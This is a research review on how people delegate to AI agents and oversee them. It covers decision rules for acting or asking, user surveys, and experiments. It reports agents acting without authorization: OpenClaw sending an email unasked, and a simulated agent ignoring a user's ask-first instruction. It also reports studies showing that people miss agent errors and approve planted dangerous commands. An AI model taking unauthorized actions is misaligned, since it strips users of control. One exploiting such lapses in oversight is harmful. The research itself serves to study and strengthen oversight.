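In Fleming and Cohen's design, the agent asks the user when two actions score almost the same. It decides whether to interrupt based on how close the scores are, how important the actions are, how often it has bothered the user recently, and a "bother" threshold that the user sets. Questions that don't justify an interruption wait in a box on the screen. Once the user has chosen "Hockey" for a message from David, the agent offers to make that a rule, either for David's messages or for everyone's, and keeps the rule in a list that the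 user can inspect. This should make the agent easier to understand, but Fleming and Cohen did not report a test with users.

The argument for gradual learning also depended on the technology of the time. The MIT agents did little at first because they had almost no information about their users. An agent that can write a good reply on its first day will do little at first only if its maker or user limits what it does.

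The design researcher Donald Norman thought that people could accept agents if they felt in control of them. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997), he wrote that users need to be able to see what an agent has done, trace its steps and undo them. They also need to know that it won't take expensive or unwanted actions without explicit permission. He expected confidence to come slowly, since drivers had taken decades to accept automatic chokes and transmissions.

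Norman also predicted that people would at first want to know about everything an agent did, but would find full reports annoying once they trusted it. He therefore wanted users to be able to reduce the reporting. He suspected that they would always want a complete record available, just as people look through their bank statements although they seldom find a mistake. If he was right, users who stop reading an agent's log may still object to losing it.

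### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

The MIT design left users to work out how high to set a threshold, whereas Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research derived it from the benefits and drawbacks of each outcome. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he set out to combine direct manipulation with automation, and illustrated his approach with LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings.

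Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the user wants a particular action. The agent compares two expected values, where u is the value of an outcome to the user:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Suppose that a right action is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and sending an unwanted email is worth −9. If p is the probability that the action is right, the expected value of sending is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 0.9. If misfiling a message is worth −1, the expected value of filing is p − (1 − p), so the agent should file whenever p is above 0.5. When p is 0.7 for both actions, the agent should therefore file a message but not send one.

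Asking the user is a third option, with a value of its own. Suppose the user always gives the right answer and the only cost is the interruption, c. Asking is then worth p − c, and the agent should choose as follows:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Cost of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | 9 | 0.1 | p below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| File a message | 1 | 0.1 | p below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
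| Send an email | 9 | 0.6 | p below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.93 | above 0.93 |
| File a message | 1 | 0.6 | p below 0.50 | never | above 0.50 |

When asking barely disturbs the user, the agent has two thresholds, which correspond roughly to tell-me and do-it. When the user is busy and an interruption is more disruptive, the agent should stop asking about filing but still ask before sending most emails.

These results depend on the user reading each question properly. If users approve everything without looking, asking has the same result as acting but also interrupts them. The rule also needs a real probability, which the MIT score is not, so a designer can't simply set the do-it threshold on that score to 0.9. The hockey message had a confidence of 0.04, although "David" was about as likely to be right as "Hockey".

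People may also dislike an agent acting without permission even when it does the right thing. The rule can account for this by giving right actions a lower value. If unrequested filing is worth only 0.5 when it is right and still -1 when it is wrong, the agent should act only when its probability of being right is above 0.67, instead of above 0.5. But a designer needs to know how much users mind in order to set that value.

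### How much autonomy users said they wanted

In *User–interface agent interaction*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2004) surveyed 42 people about agents that could warn them, make suggestions or act for them. About five had developed such agents. Most of the others had used them occasionally, for instance to manage a calendar or search the web. About ten knew only the assistants in Microsoft Office and based their answers partly on what they expected an agent to be like.

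No participant wanted an agent that always acted autonomously. Forty-five per cent would let it act if they knew exactly what it was going to do, 36% only when they asked it to, and 15% only in situations that could not compromise them. The other 4% would never let it act. Seventy per cent of the least experienced group wanted the agent to stay in the background until called, compared with 30% of the occasional users. People may lose their fear of agents as they gain experience, or those who dislike agents may avoid using them. The difference is also very uncertain because the least experienced group had only about ten people.

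Seventy-six per cent of participants didn't mind interruptions if the matter was important and relevant, 14% always rejected them and 10% never minded them. Two thirds preferred the agent to notify them that it had a suggestion rather than show it straight away.

Ninety per cent of participants said they tolerated an agent's mistakes better at the start than after working with it for a long time. This supports letting an agent begin with suggestions, so that its early mistakes do little harm and happen while users are patient. It also fits poorly with the Beta model, in which the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. But participants were describing their own tolerance, and nobody measured their reactions to early or late mistakes.

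The answers also suggest a weakness in the do-it threshold. An agent may correctly predict what a user would do about two overlapping meetings, even though the user wants only to be warned and then sort it out personally. As the problem recurs, the agent becomes more confident in its prediction and so more likely to act against the user's wishes.

Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, built an agent that learned what kind of help a user wanted in each situation. They compared it with a confidence-based agent on 39 sets of calendar interactions, which they had constructed from the stated preferences of 12 users. Their agent gave the right kind of help 70% of the time, and the confidence-based one 60%. Their agent still chose wrongly in almost a third of cases, even though the test favoured an agent designed to learn users' preferences, since the same preferences were used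 to build the data and to decide which answers were right.

### Control and accountability in booking travel

People also avoid delegating because they remain responsible for the result. In 1997 Milewski and Lewis defined delegation as passing on responsibility for a task, with the authority to act, "but without giving up control, or ultimate accountability". In *The Buck Stops There* (2014), Stout, Dennis and Wells connect this definition with research on managers, who may keep a task because they dislike risk, want control or distrust a subordinate. The three researchers expected people who felt more accountable for an outcome to delegate less to software too.

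They tested this with 94 graduate business students, who read about a fictional agent called TARA that could book their travel to job interviews and record the expenses. In one version, TARA made the booking on its own. In the other, it recommended one option, listed several alternatives, and booked only after the student approved one. The researchers also varied how closely the university and employers would examine the arrangements, and asked the students how accountable they felt.

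Students were more willing to delegate when they had to approve the booking. This difference accounted for about 10% of the variation in their answers, while their trust in the agent accounted for about 33%. Stout and colleagues conclude that full autonomy may be the wrong design for most users. But the version with approval also offered a choice of bookings, which may explain some of its appeal.

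Contrary to the prediction, students who felt more accountable were more willing to delegate. The researchers suspect that these students saw the agent as something to blame if the trip went wrong, but did not test this. Alternatively, students who expected to have to justify their expenses may have liked the idea of a system that recorded their spending. The students never used TARA, and reported their willingness to delegate in a questionnaire that took less than half an hour.

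### Delegating with real food and real money

Verame (2018), in *Helping Users Adopt and Delegate Agency to Autonomous Agents in Everyday Life*, studied what people did after they had delegated something. In one study, five existing subscribers and six new subscribers to a community farm's vegetable boxes kept diaries about the boxes for two weeks. The farm chose most of the contents. Like users of a software agent, its customers hand over a decision without knowing exactly what they will get.

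Participants let the farm choose their vegetables for reasons that had little to do with saving effort, such as supporting local growers and discovering new vegetables. The farm announced the contents two or three days ahead, and one participant planned the rest of the weekly shop around the list. People hid vegetables they disliked in soup or gave them to housemates. Only one used the option to exclude an item, after receiving some green tomatoes. Participants could accept decisions they hadn't made because they knew about them in advance and could work around bad ones, which is much harder after an agent has sent an email.

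Verame's second study used real software agents and real money. Twenty people each had 20 minutes to buy eight groceries, and they kept whatever was left of a £12.50 budget. They could also earn money by tagging pictures, so supervising an agent left them less time to earn. The agents looked for other buyers to share wholesale packs with. For half the participants, the agent sought a fair split, and for the other half it offered to pay 10% less than the shop price, even if the other buyer paid less.

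Participants bought 95% of their items through agents, but they kept control of the purchases. They set 96% of the 324 agents they created to ask before buying, 4% to buy and then tell them, and none to buy without telling them. They turned down an average of 51% of the offers from agents that paid 10% below the shop price, compared with 14% from the fair agents, although both saved them money. Both figures include offers they let expire after a minute.

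Users of Claude Code, by contrast, accept nearly all approval prompts. Verame's participants had an easy question to judge and a standard of fairness that one of the agents didn't share, so they used approval to apply their own values as well as to catch mistakes. Many later accepted deals they considered unfair, because refusing didn't lead to a better offer.

Only two people let their agents buy first and tell them afterwards. Both had the fair agent and wanted to spend their time tagging pictures instead of checking offers. They knew that any price the agent found would be lower than the shop's.

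## Experiments on whether the person or the task decides delegation

Two experiments from 2026 measured different aspects of delegation and seem to disagree about whether it depends more on the person or on the task. Pochampally and colleagues measured how much control students wanted over an agent they had to use. Students trusted the agent less, and wanted much more say over it, when it sent an email than when it did other jobs. Dizon and colleagues measured how often students chose to use an assistant. Some students used it far more than others, but the type of task had no clear effect.

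### Five tasks, one of which sent an email

The 20 students in the OpenClaw experiment studied computer science at Virginia Tech. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. Each student gave OpenClaw the same five tasks in the same order and rated it from 1 to 5 after each one. The students knew that the documents were invented and that the email went to a test account.

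| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers compared the tasks with a Friedman test, which is based on how each person ranked them. If the tasks had made no difference, differences this large would occur about three times in a thousand for trust (p = .003) and less than once in a thousand for the wish to be asked. Trust was significantly lower for the email than for the deadline search, the internship comparison and the file check, with effect sizes (r) of .57 to .64. Researchers usually call anything above .5 large. The wish to be asked was significantly higher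 for the email than for each of the other four tasks, with r above .75 each time.

Students mainly wanted a chance to stop the email before it went out. They did not think it needed significantly more supervision or more checking afterwards.

Students rated the file check much like the low-stakes tasks, although Pochampally and colleagues had expected it to have the highest stakes, because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong version of an assignment. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve an action. They suspect that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and that someone else will see.

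That seems plausible, but the experiment can't separate reversibility and visibility from several other differences between the tasks. In the file check, OpenClaw only gave an answer, and the student would still have had to submit the file. The email was the only task in which the agent contacted anyone. It also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect weaker work. It always came second, when students had seen the agent do only one other task. The researchers propose varying reversibility and visibility separately, while keeping the stakes the same, to find out which one matters.

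The students also disliked that OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. If the agent had paused before acting, they might have trusted it similarly on all five tasks.

### Delegation regret

When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking. Eighteen wanted a preview. The students agreed this closely even though the researchers had picked them partly for their different views on control. Of the 64 students surveyed for the selection, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, 6% preferred to delegate fully, and 5% preferred to do everything by hand.

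Most of the students thought the email itself was adequate or good. One said that OpenClaw "did a good job with the information provided" but that sending the email without a second look was risky. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for a user's regret that an agent acted without authorization, even though its work was good. Better output would not resolve this regret. An explanation afterwards would not either, since these students understood what the agent had done.

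One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The student might have wanted to add or remove some context. Users can authorize the task in advance, but they can't approve the wording until they've seen it. If many users think this way, an agent can follow an instruction exactly and still do something its user would have stopped.

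In the scheduling task, OpenClaw did something similar but milder when it saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it. A stray file is easy to delete, and eight of the 20 students expressed surprise, whereas all of them objected to the unannounced email.

The evidence for delegation regret has some weaknesses. The researchers asked students to name something confusing or risky, so although all 20 did, some might not have complained unprompted. The researchers also didn't have students rate regret directly, but inferred it from comments that combined satisfaction with the work and discomfort about the action. An average success rating of 3.70 suggests that some students had doubts about the email too. The sessions ended too early to show whether regret would make students delegate less.

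### Trust over a simulated week

A later experiment avoided uneven work by making the agent's results correct every time. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 students and professionals read four logs, each describing a week with an agent. In one log, a language student tells the agent to ask for confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. On day 2 it asks, and the student approves. On day 4 it adds a session without asking and then reports it. The session fits the calendar and covers the right material.

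Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. The agent sometimes followed the user's wishes about when to ask and sometimes ignored them, in some logs by asking again after the user had told it to go ahead.

| Earlier action | Next action | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Respected the user's wishes | Respected them | +0.17 |
| Respected the user's wishes | Ignored them | −1.86 |
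| Ignored the user's wishes | Respected them | +1.27 |
| Ignored the user's wishes | Ignored them | −0.44 |

Trust fell more than it recovered. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, since trust that starts near 5 has more room to fall than to rise. But in a log where the agent respected the user's wishes, then ignored them, then respected them again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One participant explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

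The Beta model predicts trust from counts of successes and failures. If success only means getting the task right, every action in these logs was a success, so the model would predict that trust never fell, even though it did fall. The model could still work if unauthorized actions counted as failures, but then a company couldn't estimate its users' trust from the agent's error rate alone.

Unnecessary questions also lowered trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after the user had told it not to. But acting without permission seems to bother people more. Oh and colleagues had participants choose between an agent that respected the user's wishes about asking but did slightly incomplete work, and one that ignored those wishes but did complete work. When the user had demanded approval, participants chose the first agent 68.3% of the time. When the user had told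 the agent to go ahead without asking, they chose the first agent only 15.0% of the time and otherwise accepted the one that asked anyway.

Participants' own preferences made little difference to which agent they picked. When two agents did equally good work, participants picked the one that respected the user's wishes in 85.7% of cases where they shared those wishes and 90.6% of cases where they didn't. This shows that people can judge an agent by someone else's rules, but the researchers had asked participants to set their own preferences aside, so it doesn't show that those preferences are unimportant. Participants also read the whole "week" in less than an hour, and their own calendars weren't at risk. Real users might forget one unwanted entry within days, or might switch the agent off and never give it a chance to recover.

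### Who chose to use the assistant

Dizon and colleagues let some students choose whether to use an agent, whereas the OpenClaw experiment required all of its students to use one. They built delegAgents, a website for managing posts and user accounts, with an assistant that could carry out the same operations in response to a typed request. Of the 73 students, 23 had no assistant, 25 could choose whether to use it, and 25 were told to rely on it as much as possible. All did the same 16 tasks, each of which involved reading, creating, updating or deleting a record.

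The researchers expected students to use the assistant less for risky operations, especially deletion. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per reading task, 0.39 per deletion, 0.35 per creation and 0.25 per update. These differences were not statistically significant (p = .086), and deletion had one of the two highest averages.

That is weak evidence against an effect of risk because only three of the 16 tasks were deletions, and Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Counting messages also doesn't measure how carefully a student delegates. A student who has to repeat a failed request three times looks more reliant than one whose first request works.

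Differences between students were much clearer. They accounted for about half the variance in use of the assistant, which the researchers express as an intraclass correlation, or ICC, of .50. In its simplest form,

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + remaining variance)

Suppose two users, Cara and Dev, each have ten emails to send to clients and ten to send to colleagues. They let an agent send this many:

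| User | Emails to clients | Emails to colleagues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The overall average is 4. Each user's average is 2 away from it, so the variance between people is 2², or 4. Each number is also 2 away from that user's average, so the remaining variance is 4 as well. The ICC is 4 / (4 + 4), or .50. It would be 1 if Cara and Dev each treated clients and colleagues alike, and 0 if the two users had the same average.

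In this example the task matters as much as the person, because both users delegate four more emails when writing to colleagues. But if Dev instead delegated eight emails to clients and four to colleagues, the ICC would still be .50, even though the type of email would make no difference on average. An ICC of .50 therefore isn't enough to conclude that the person matters more than the task. In the website experiment, the type of operation explained little of the variance, but Dizon and colleagues don't give a comparable share for the 16 individual tasks. They also calculated their ICC on a transformed scale suited to counts, so it doesn't correspond to exactly half the variance in the raw number of messages.

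The instruction to rely on the assistant raised its average use only modestly. Some students in that group used it on many tasks and others hardly at all. The ICC stayed at .50 after the researchers accounted for the instruction. So one sentence at the start of a session did little to change people's habits.

Dizon and colleagues suggest that propensity to trust may explain those habits, but they did not measure it. The habits may instead depend on how easily each student found their way around the website. The group with the instruction averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 in the group without an assistant, but didn't finish significantly faster. Students who already knew which button to press may have seen typing a request as extra work, however much they trusted the assistant.

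### Whether the two results conflict

A student could ask the assistant to delete a record and still want it to ask for confirmation first. That would count as use of the assistant in the website experiment and as a wish for approval in the OpenClaw experiment. The results would conflict only if people who want more control also delegate less, and neither experiment tested that.

The consequences of the tasks also differed. Deleting a record from a test website affects nobody, and the site showed students the result straight away. An email goes to another person, and the students reacted to that idea even when using a test account.

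Students also differed widely in some of their OpenClaw ratings. For the file check, their wish to be asked averaged 2.40 with a standard deviation of 1.39, so some wanted the agent to ask and others didn't care. For the email, the standard deviation was only 0.81, because nearly everyone's rating was close to the top of the scale.

By a rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations, the choice of task accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust and about 31% in the wish to be asked. The rest comes from students rating the same task differently. Part of this remainder is chance, or a student's reaction to one task, so it isn't equivalent to the ICC. Still, Pochampally and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that people calibrate trust per task and not per agent. The students agreed only weakly on which tasks deserved more trust. Kendall's W, which runs from 0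 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was .20 for trust and .44 for the wish to be asked.

Without the email, differences between tasks account for less than 2% of the variation on both measures. The results for the other four tasks roughly match those of Dizon and colleagues, with large differences between people and almost none between tasks. The website experiment had no task like the email. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with people differing a lot over routine work inside their own files and records, but mostly agreeing that an agent should ask before it contacts someone else.

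This pattern depends on a single email task and 20 students. Both experiments also used one short session and a fixed task order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparisons between tasks. Any estimate of how much the person matters also depends on who takes part, and students at one university probably differ less from each other than users of a popular email agent do.

### An experiment that measured both the person and the task

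In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured participants' propensity to trust before they had seen the AI do anything, and varied the order of the tasks. The 240 participants, all American adults, were given ten questions in each of three areas: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. For each question, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, making 7,200 choices in total. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every question.

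Both the person and the task affected how much people delegated. People with a higher propensity to trust delegated more, and people overall delegated more on travel and pictures than on grammar. Before seeing any of the AI's answers in an area, people expected it to be right 8.43 percentage points more often for each extra point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust.

Propensity had a fairly small effect on delegation through expectations. Biswas and colleagues found that people delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. By their estimates, someone who would let the AI answer half the time would let it answer about 54% of the time if they expected it to be 8.43 points more accurate. Among people who thought equally well of the AI, those with more self-confidence answered more questions themselves.

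Experience with one task also influenced the next. People whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task had expectations about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks had little in common. A user who has watched an email agent find old invoices reliably may therefore start out trusting it more to answer customers. To reconcile this with their own results, Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general idea of how competent an agent is, but still decide separately for each kind of action whether they want it to ask.

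People were also slow to change their minds about the AI's accuracy. The researchers asked participants how they would react to one right or one wrong answer, and used this to calculate how far each real answer should have moved them under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on new evidence. For example, someone who thinks the AI is 60% accurate, and gives that opinion as much weight as nine past answers, should move to 64% after one correct answer. On average, people moved only about half as far as the rule required, or to about 62% in this example. Differences in users' initial expectations will therefore last longer than the rule predicts, and differences in how much they delegate may too.

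The comparison between tasks has an important flaw, because the AI was always worst at grammar and best at pictures. People may have kept the grammar questions because they like to judge grammar themselves, or because they saw the AI get most of them wrong. The choices also didn't involve any actions that were hard to undo. The experiment is better evidence about how expectations affect delegation than about which tasks people want to control.

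There is little sign that people who enjoy mental effort delegate less. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), they were not significantly less likely to use AI on a task, while people with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to use it. Biswas and colleagues also found that enjoying mental effort had no reliable effect on delegation. What people expect from AI seems to predict delegation better than how much they enjoy mental effort.

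### How consistent people are across tasks

If delegation depended mainly on personality, the same person should behave similarly in very different situations. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each doing 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the other ten themselves. They could pause the agent at any time, take over, and hand control back.

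The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how often, how much, and when they stepped in, and whether they then returned control. The hands-off group never stepped in. The collaborative group made short corrections and gave control back. The hands-on group stepped in often and took turns with the agent. The takeover group stepped in rarely and late, but tended to finish the job themselves. Counting interruptions alone would miss the difference between the collaborative and takeover groups, because someone who takes over once and finishes the task keeps more control than someone who makes two quick corrections.

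The evidence is thin for Guo and colleagues' claim that these styles are consistent across tasks. They set their sorting method to find four groups, so it would have produced four whatever the data looked like, and with only 20 people the groups were small. They also trained models to predict when a user would step in, which was a better test. The models for the hands-on and collaborative groups predicted their own group's behaviour best, as they should if the styles are real. But the hands-on model predicted the takeover group's behaviour better than that group's own model did, perhaps because the takeover model had only 11 interventions to learn from.

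The type of task mattered here too. Participants took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the shared tasks, compared with 0.9 of 7.0 on tasks they had chosen. They often stepped in because the agent was stuck, had clicked the wrong thing or had missed a preference they hadn't stated. Some of what looks like personal style may therefore be a response to how often the agent ran into problems.

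*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) compares the influence of the person and the situation more directly, using decisions about personal information. Participants decided which of nine versions of a piece of information someone acting for them could pass on. The versions differed in how detailed they were and how easily they identified a person. Some participants made these decisions for an AI and others for a human. One person's decisions in two different scenarios matched 64% of the time, while two people's decisions in the same scenario matched 59% of the time. The person therefore predicted decisions slightly better than the situation did, but neither predicted them well, since decisions made by coin flip would match 50% of the time.

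Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people to train an imaginary assistant by telling it what it could share with various tools. For each item, participants could answer "always", "only this time", "not this time" or "never". They chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment items but only 22.2% of finance items. When an email tool needed information for work, they chose "always" in 27.7% of answers and "only this time" in 53.6%, so most answers allowed sharing, but about half let the user decide again next time.

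The researchers then built a model to predict these choices. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time. Decisions from one to four earlier requests improved its accuracy by 10.8%, and the full model reached 85.1%. A model that always guessed "yes" might have matched the starting figure, because participants agreed to share necessary information with every tool more than 70% of the time. But the improvement suggests that a few real decisions reveal a lot about a new user.

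People were also more consistent in some areas than in others. About 85% of participants allowed everything or refused everything within entertainment and within smart-home devices, compared with 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. Wu and colleagues looked at the ten people whose answers varied most within an area. They refused to share things like bank account numbers but allowed less sensitive details, such as savings goals. All ten said that privacy was very important to them, and eight had low or moderate trust in AI, although seven of them used it often.

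Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but their results suggest that the task's effect may depend on the person. A trusting user may give an agent the same answer whatever it asks, while a wary one considers each request. If so, the task would matter most for the people who trust AI least, and an experiment that reports only averages would miss this difference.

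## Experiments on whether users catch an agent's mistakes

Students in the OpenClaw experiment wanted to approve emails before they went out, but approval only protects users who notice mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often people do so by giving them agents that make known mistakes. Participants missed many of the mistakes, and being more involved in the agent's work did not reliably make them better at judging it.

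*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as a currency exchange. About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, and the rest had to accept it. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected every action and the others only received the result, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

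A pilot group had rated exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a TV repair as riskier than the other tasks. All three came with flawed plans, while the alarm, flight and travel tasks came with correct ones, so the experiment can't show whether people check risky tasks differently from safe ones.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, where only a 5 included everything the agent needed. They also checked whether the agent's actions led to the right result. The percentages below are the share of correct results in each group.

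| Task | Plan score, original → edited | No involvement | Edited plan only | Supervised execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 → 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | 5 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
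| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People who took part in both stages got the most correct results, but their 56% was not significantly better than the 54% for people who took part in neither. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised execution reported more effort. Doing both took long enough that the researchers paid for ten minutes beyond the planned 30.

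### Fixing errors without judging the agent better

User involvement helped most when the agent had a specific fault that the user could fix. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent took only one action per step, so it always missed one. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did, although a tutorial had explained how plans should be set out. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the execution raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, so most users who supervised still let a wrong trip through.

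Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. In all four groups, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time. Half the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every one of them would also have been right 50% of the time. Participants came close to doing that. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, they trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, as calculated from the published figures.

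He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible. They were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant reported leaving most plans alone because "they looked fine". The minority who made repairs had spotted a particular fault. The others saw nothing wrong, so they had no reason to trust the plan less. Editing made people less confident in the plans, but doubting every plan more doesn't help them tell good plans from bad ones. Participants also couldn't see which action a step would turn into, or go back to the plan once the agent had started.

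One weakness of this measure is that it treats the plan's score as the right answer, even though the agent could fail with a perfect plan or succeed with an imperfect one. Someone who distrusted the plan for Japan was counted as wrong, although the agent got that trip right only 6% of the time when left alone. Trust in the finished result seems a fairer test. Participants with no involvement judged the result correctly 66% of the time. They would have scored 54% by trusting everything, so they noticed some failures. Involvement didn't help here either, since the other groups scored 64% or 65%.

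On average, user edits lowered the quality of all three perfect plans and of the TV repair plan. The damage was greatest for the alarm, where the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who edited the plan but didn't supervise its execution. Participants used the button for deleting a step 394 times, the one for adding a step 183 times and the one for splitting a step 126 times. Deleting a step also removed the details under it, which the agent needed to fill in times and amounts. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", and some people probably deleted information that looked redundant. He and colleagues also excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the average user might do slightly more damage than these figures suggest.

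### Checking the work of newer agents

The GPT-3.5-turbo agent got about a third of tasks wrong even with a perfect plan, and in almost half of those failures it couldn't produce a valid action at some step. Current agents would mostly avoid such crude mistakes, but people have had trouble checking newer agents too.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished answers were wrong. The most common reason, in six cases, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none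 of them got the right answer in the end.

The last of the three studies used GPT-5, a much stronger model. Participants had about five minutes to decide whether each of its answers to a research question was correct, and half were wrong. They saw some answers with the agent's usual record of its steps, and others with a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the usual record and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with it, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the usual record.

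Participants in the second study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, much as participants in the study by He and colleagues had trusted neat plans. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price. Checking the steps then makes the user more confident in the answer without verifying the price.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced where such checking breaks down. They had 36 people each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. (One case had no usable result.)

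In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as running an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. But in 23 cases they did only general checks of this kind. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but they misread it in five of those.

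In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had taken the passed checks as proof. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that professional developers also treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Email has no automatic test, but a polite, fluent draft may reassure people in a similar way, even if the date in it is wrong.

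Watching an agent helps with some problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did tasks on web pages designed to manipulate them, such as with a pre-ticked box to share their data. They did eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator and could stop it if they disagreed. Participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone on ten of the 16 pages, and less often on two. For pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

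Supervisors often avoided a trick without recognizing it, because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent picked. Each condition had about 11 people per page, so the figures for single pages are rough. But the results suggest that people are better at noticing when an agent does something odd than when it overlooks something.

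### One dangerous command among many

These experiments were small, and participants usually knew that their job was to check the agent's work. In 2026, Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 paid testers who were busy with coding tasks. Partway through each session, one of Claude Code's prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

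Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

The sample is large enough that the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. How well the figure applies to other users is less certain. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had none of their own code to lose. A developer with years of work on the same computer might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual.

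Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 143 who refused it may be consistently careful or may just have been paying attention at that moment. A second planted command later in the session would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic doesn't say whether the people who caught the command had more programming experience, had used agents before or trusted them less. It also doesn't say how often testers refused harmless prompts, although in ordinary use people refuse only about 3% of prompts.

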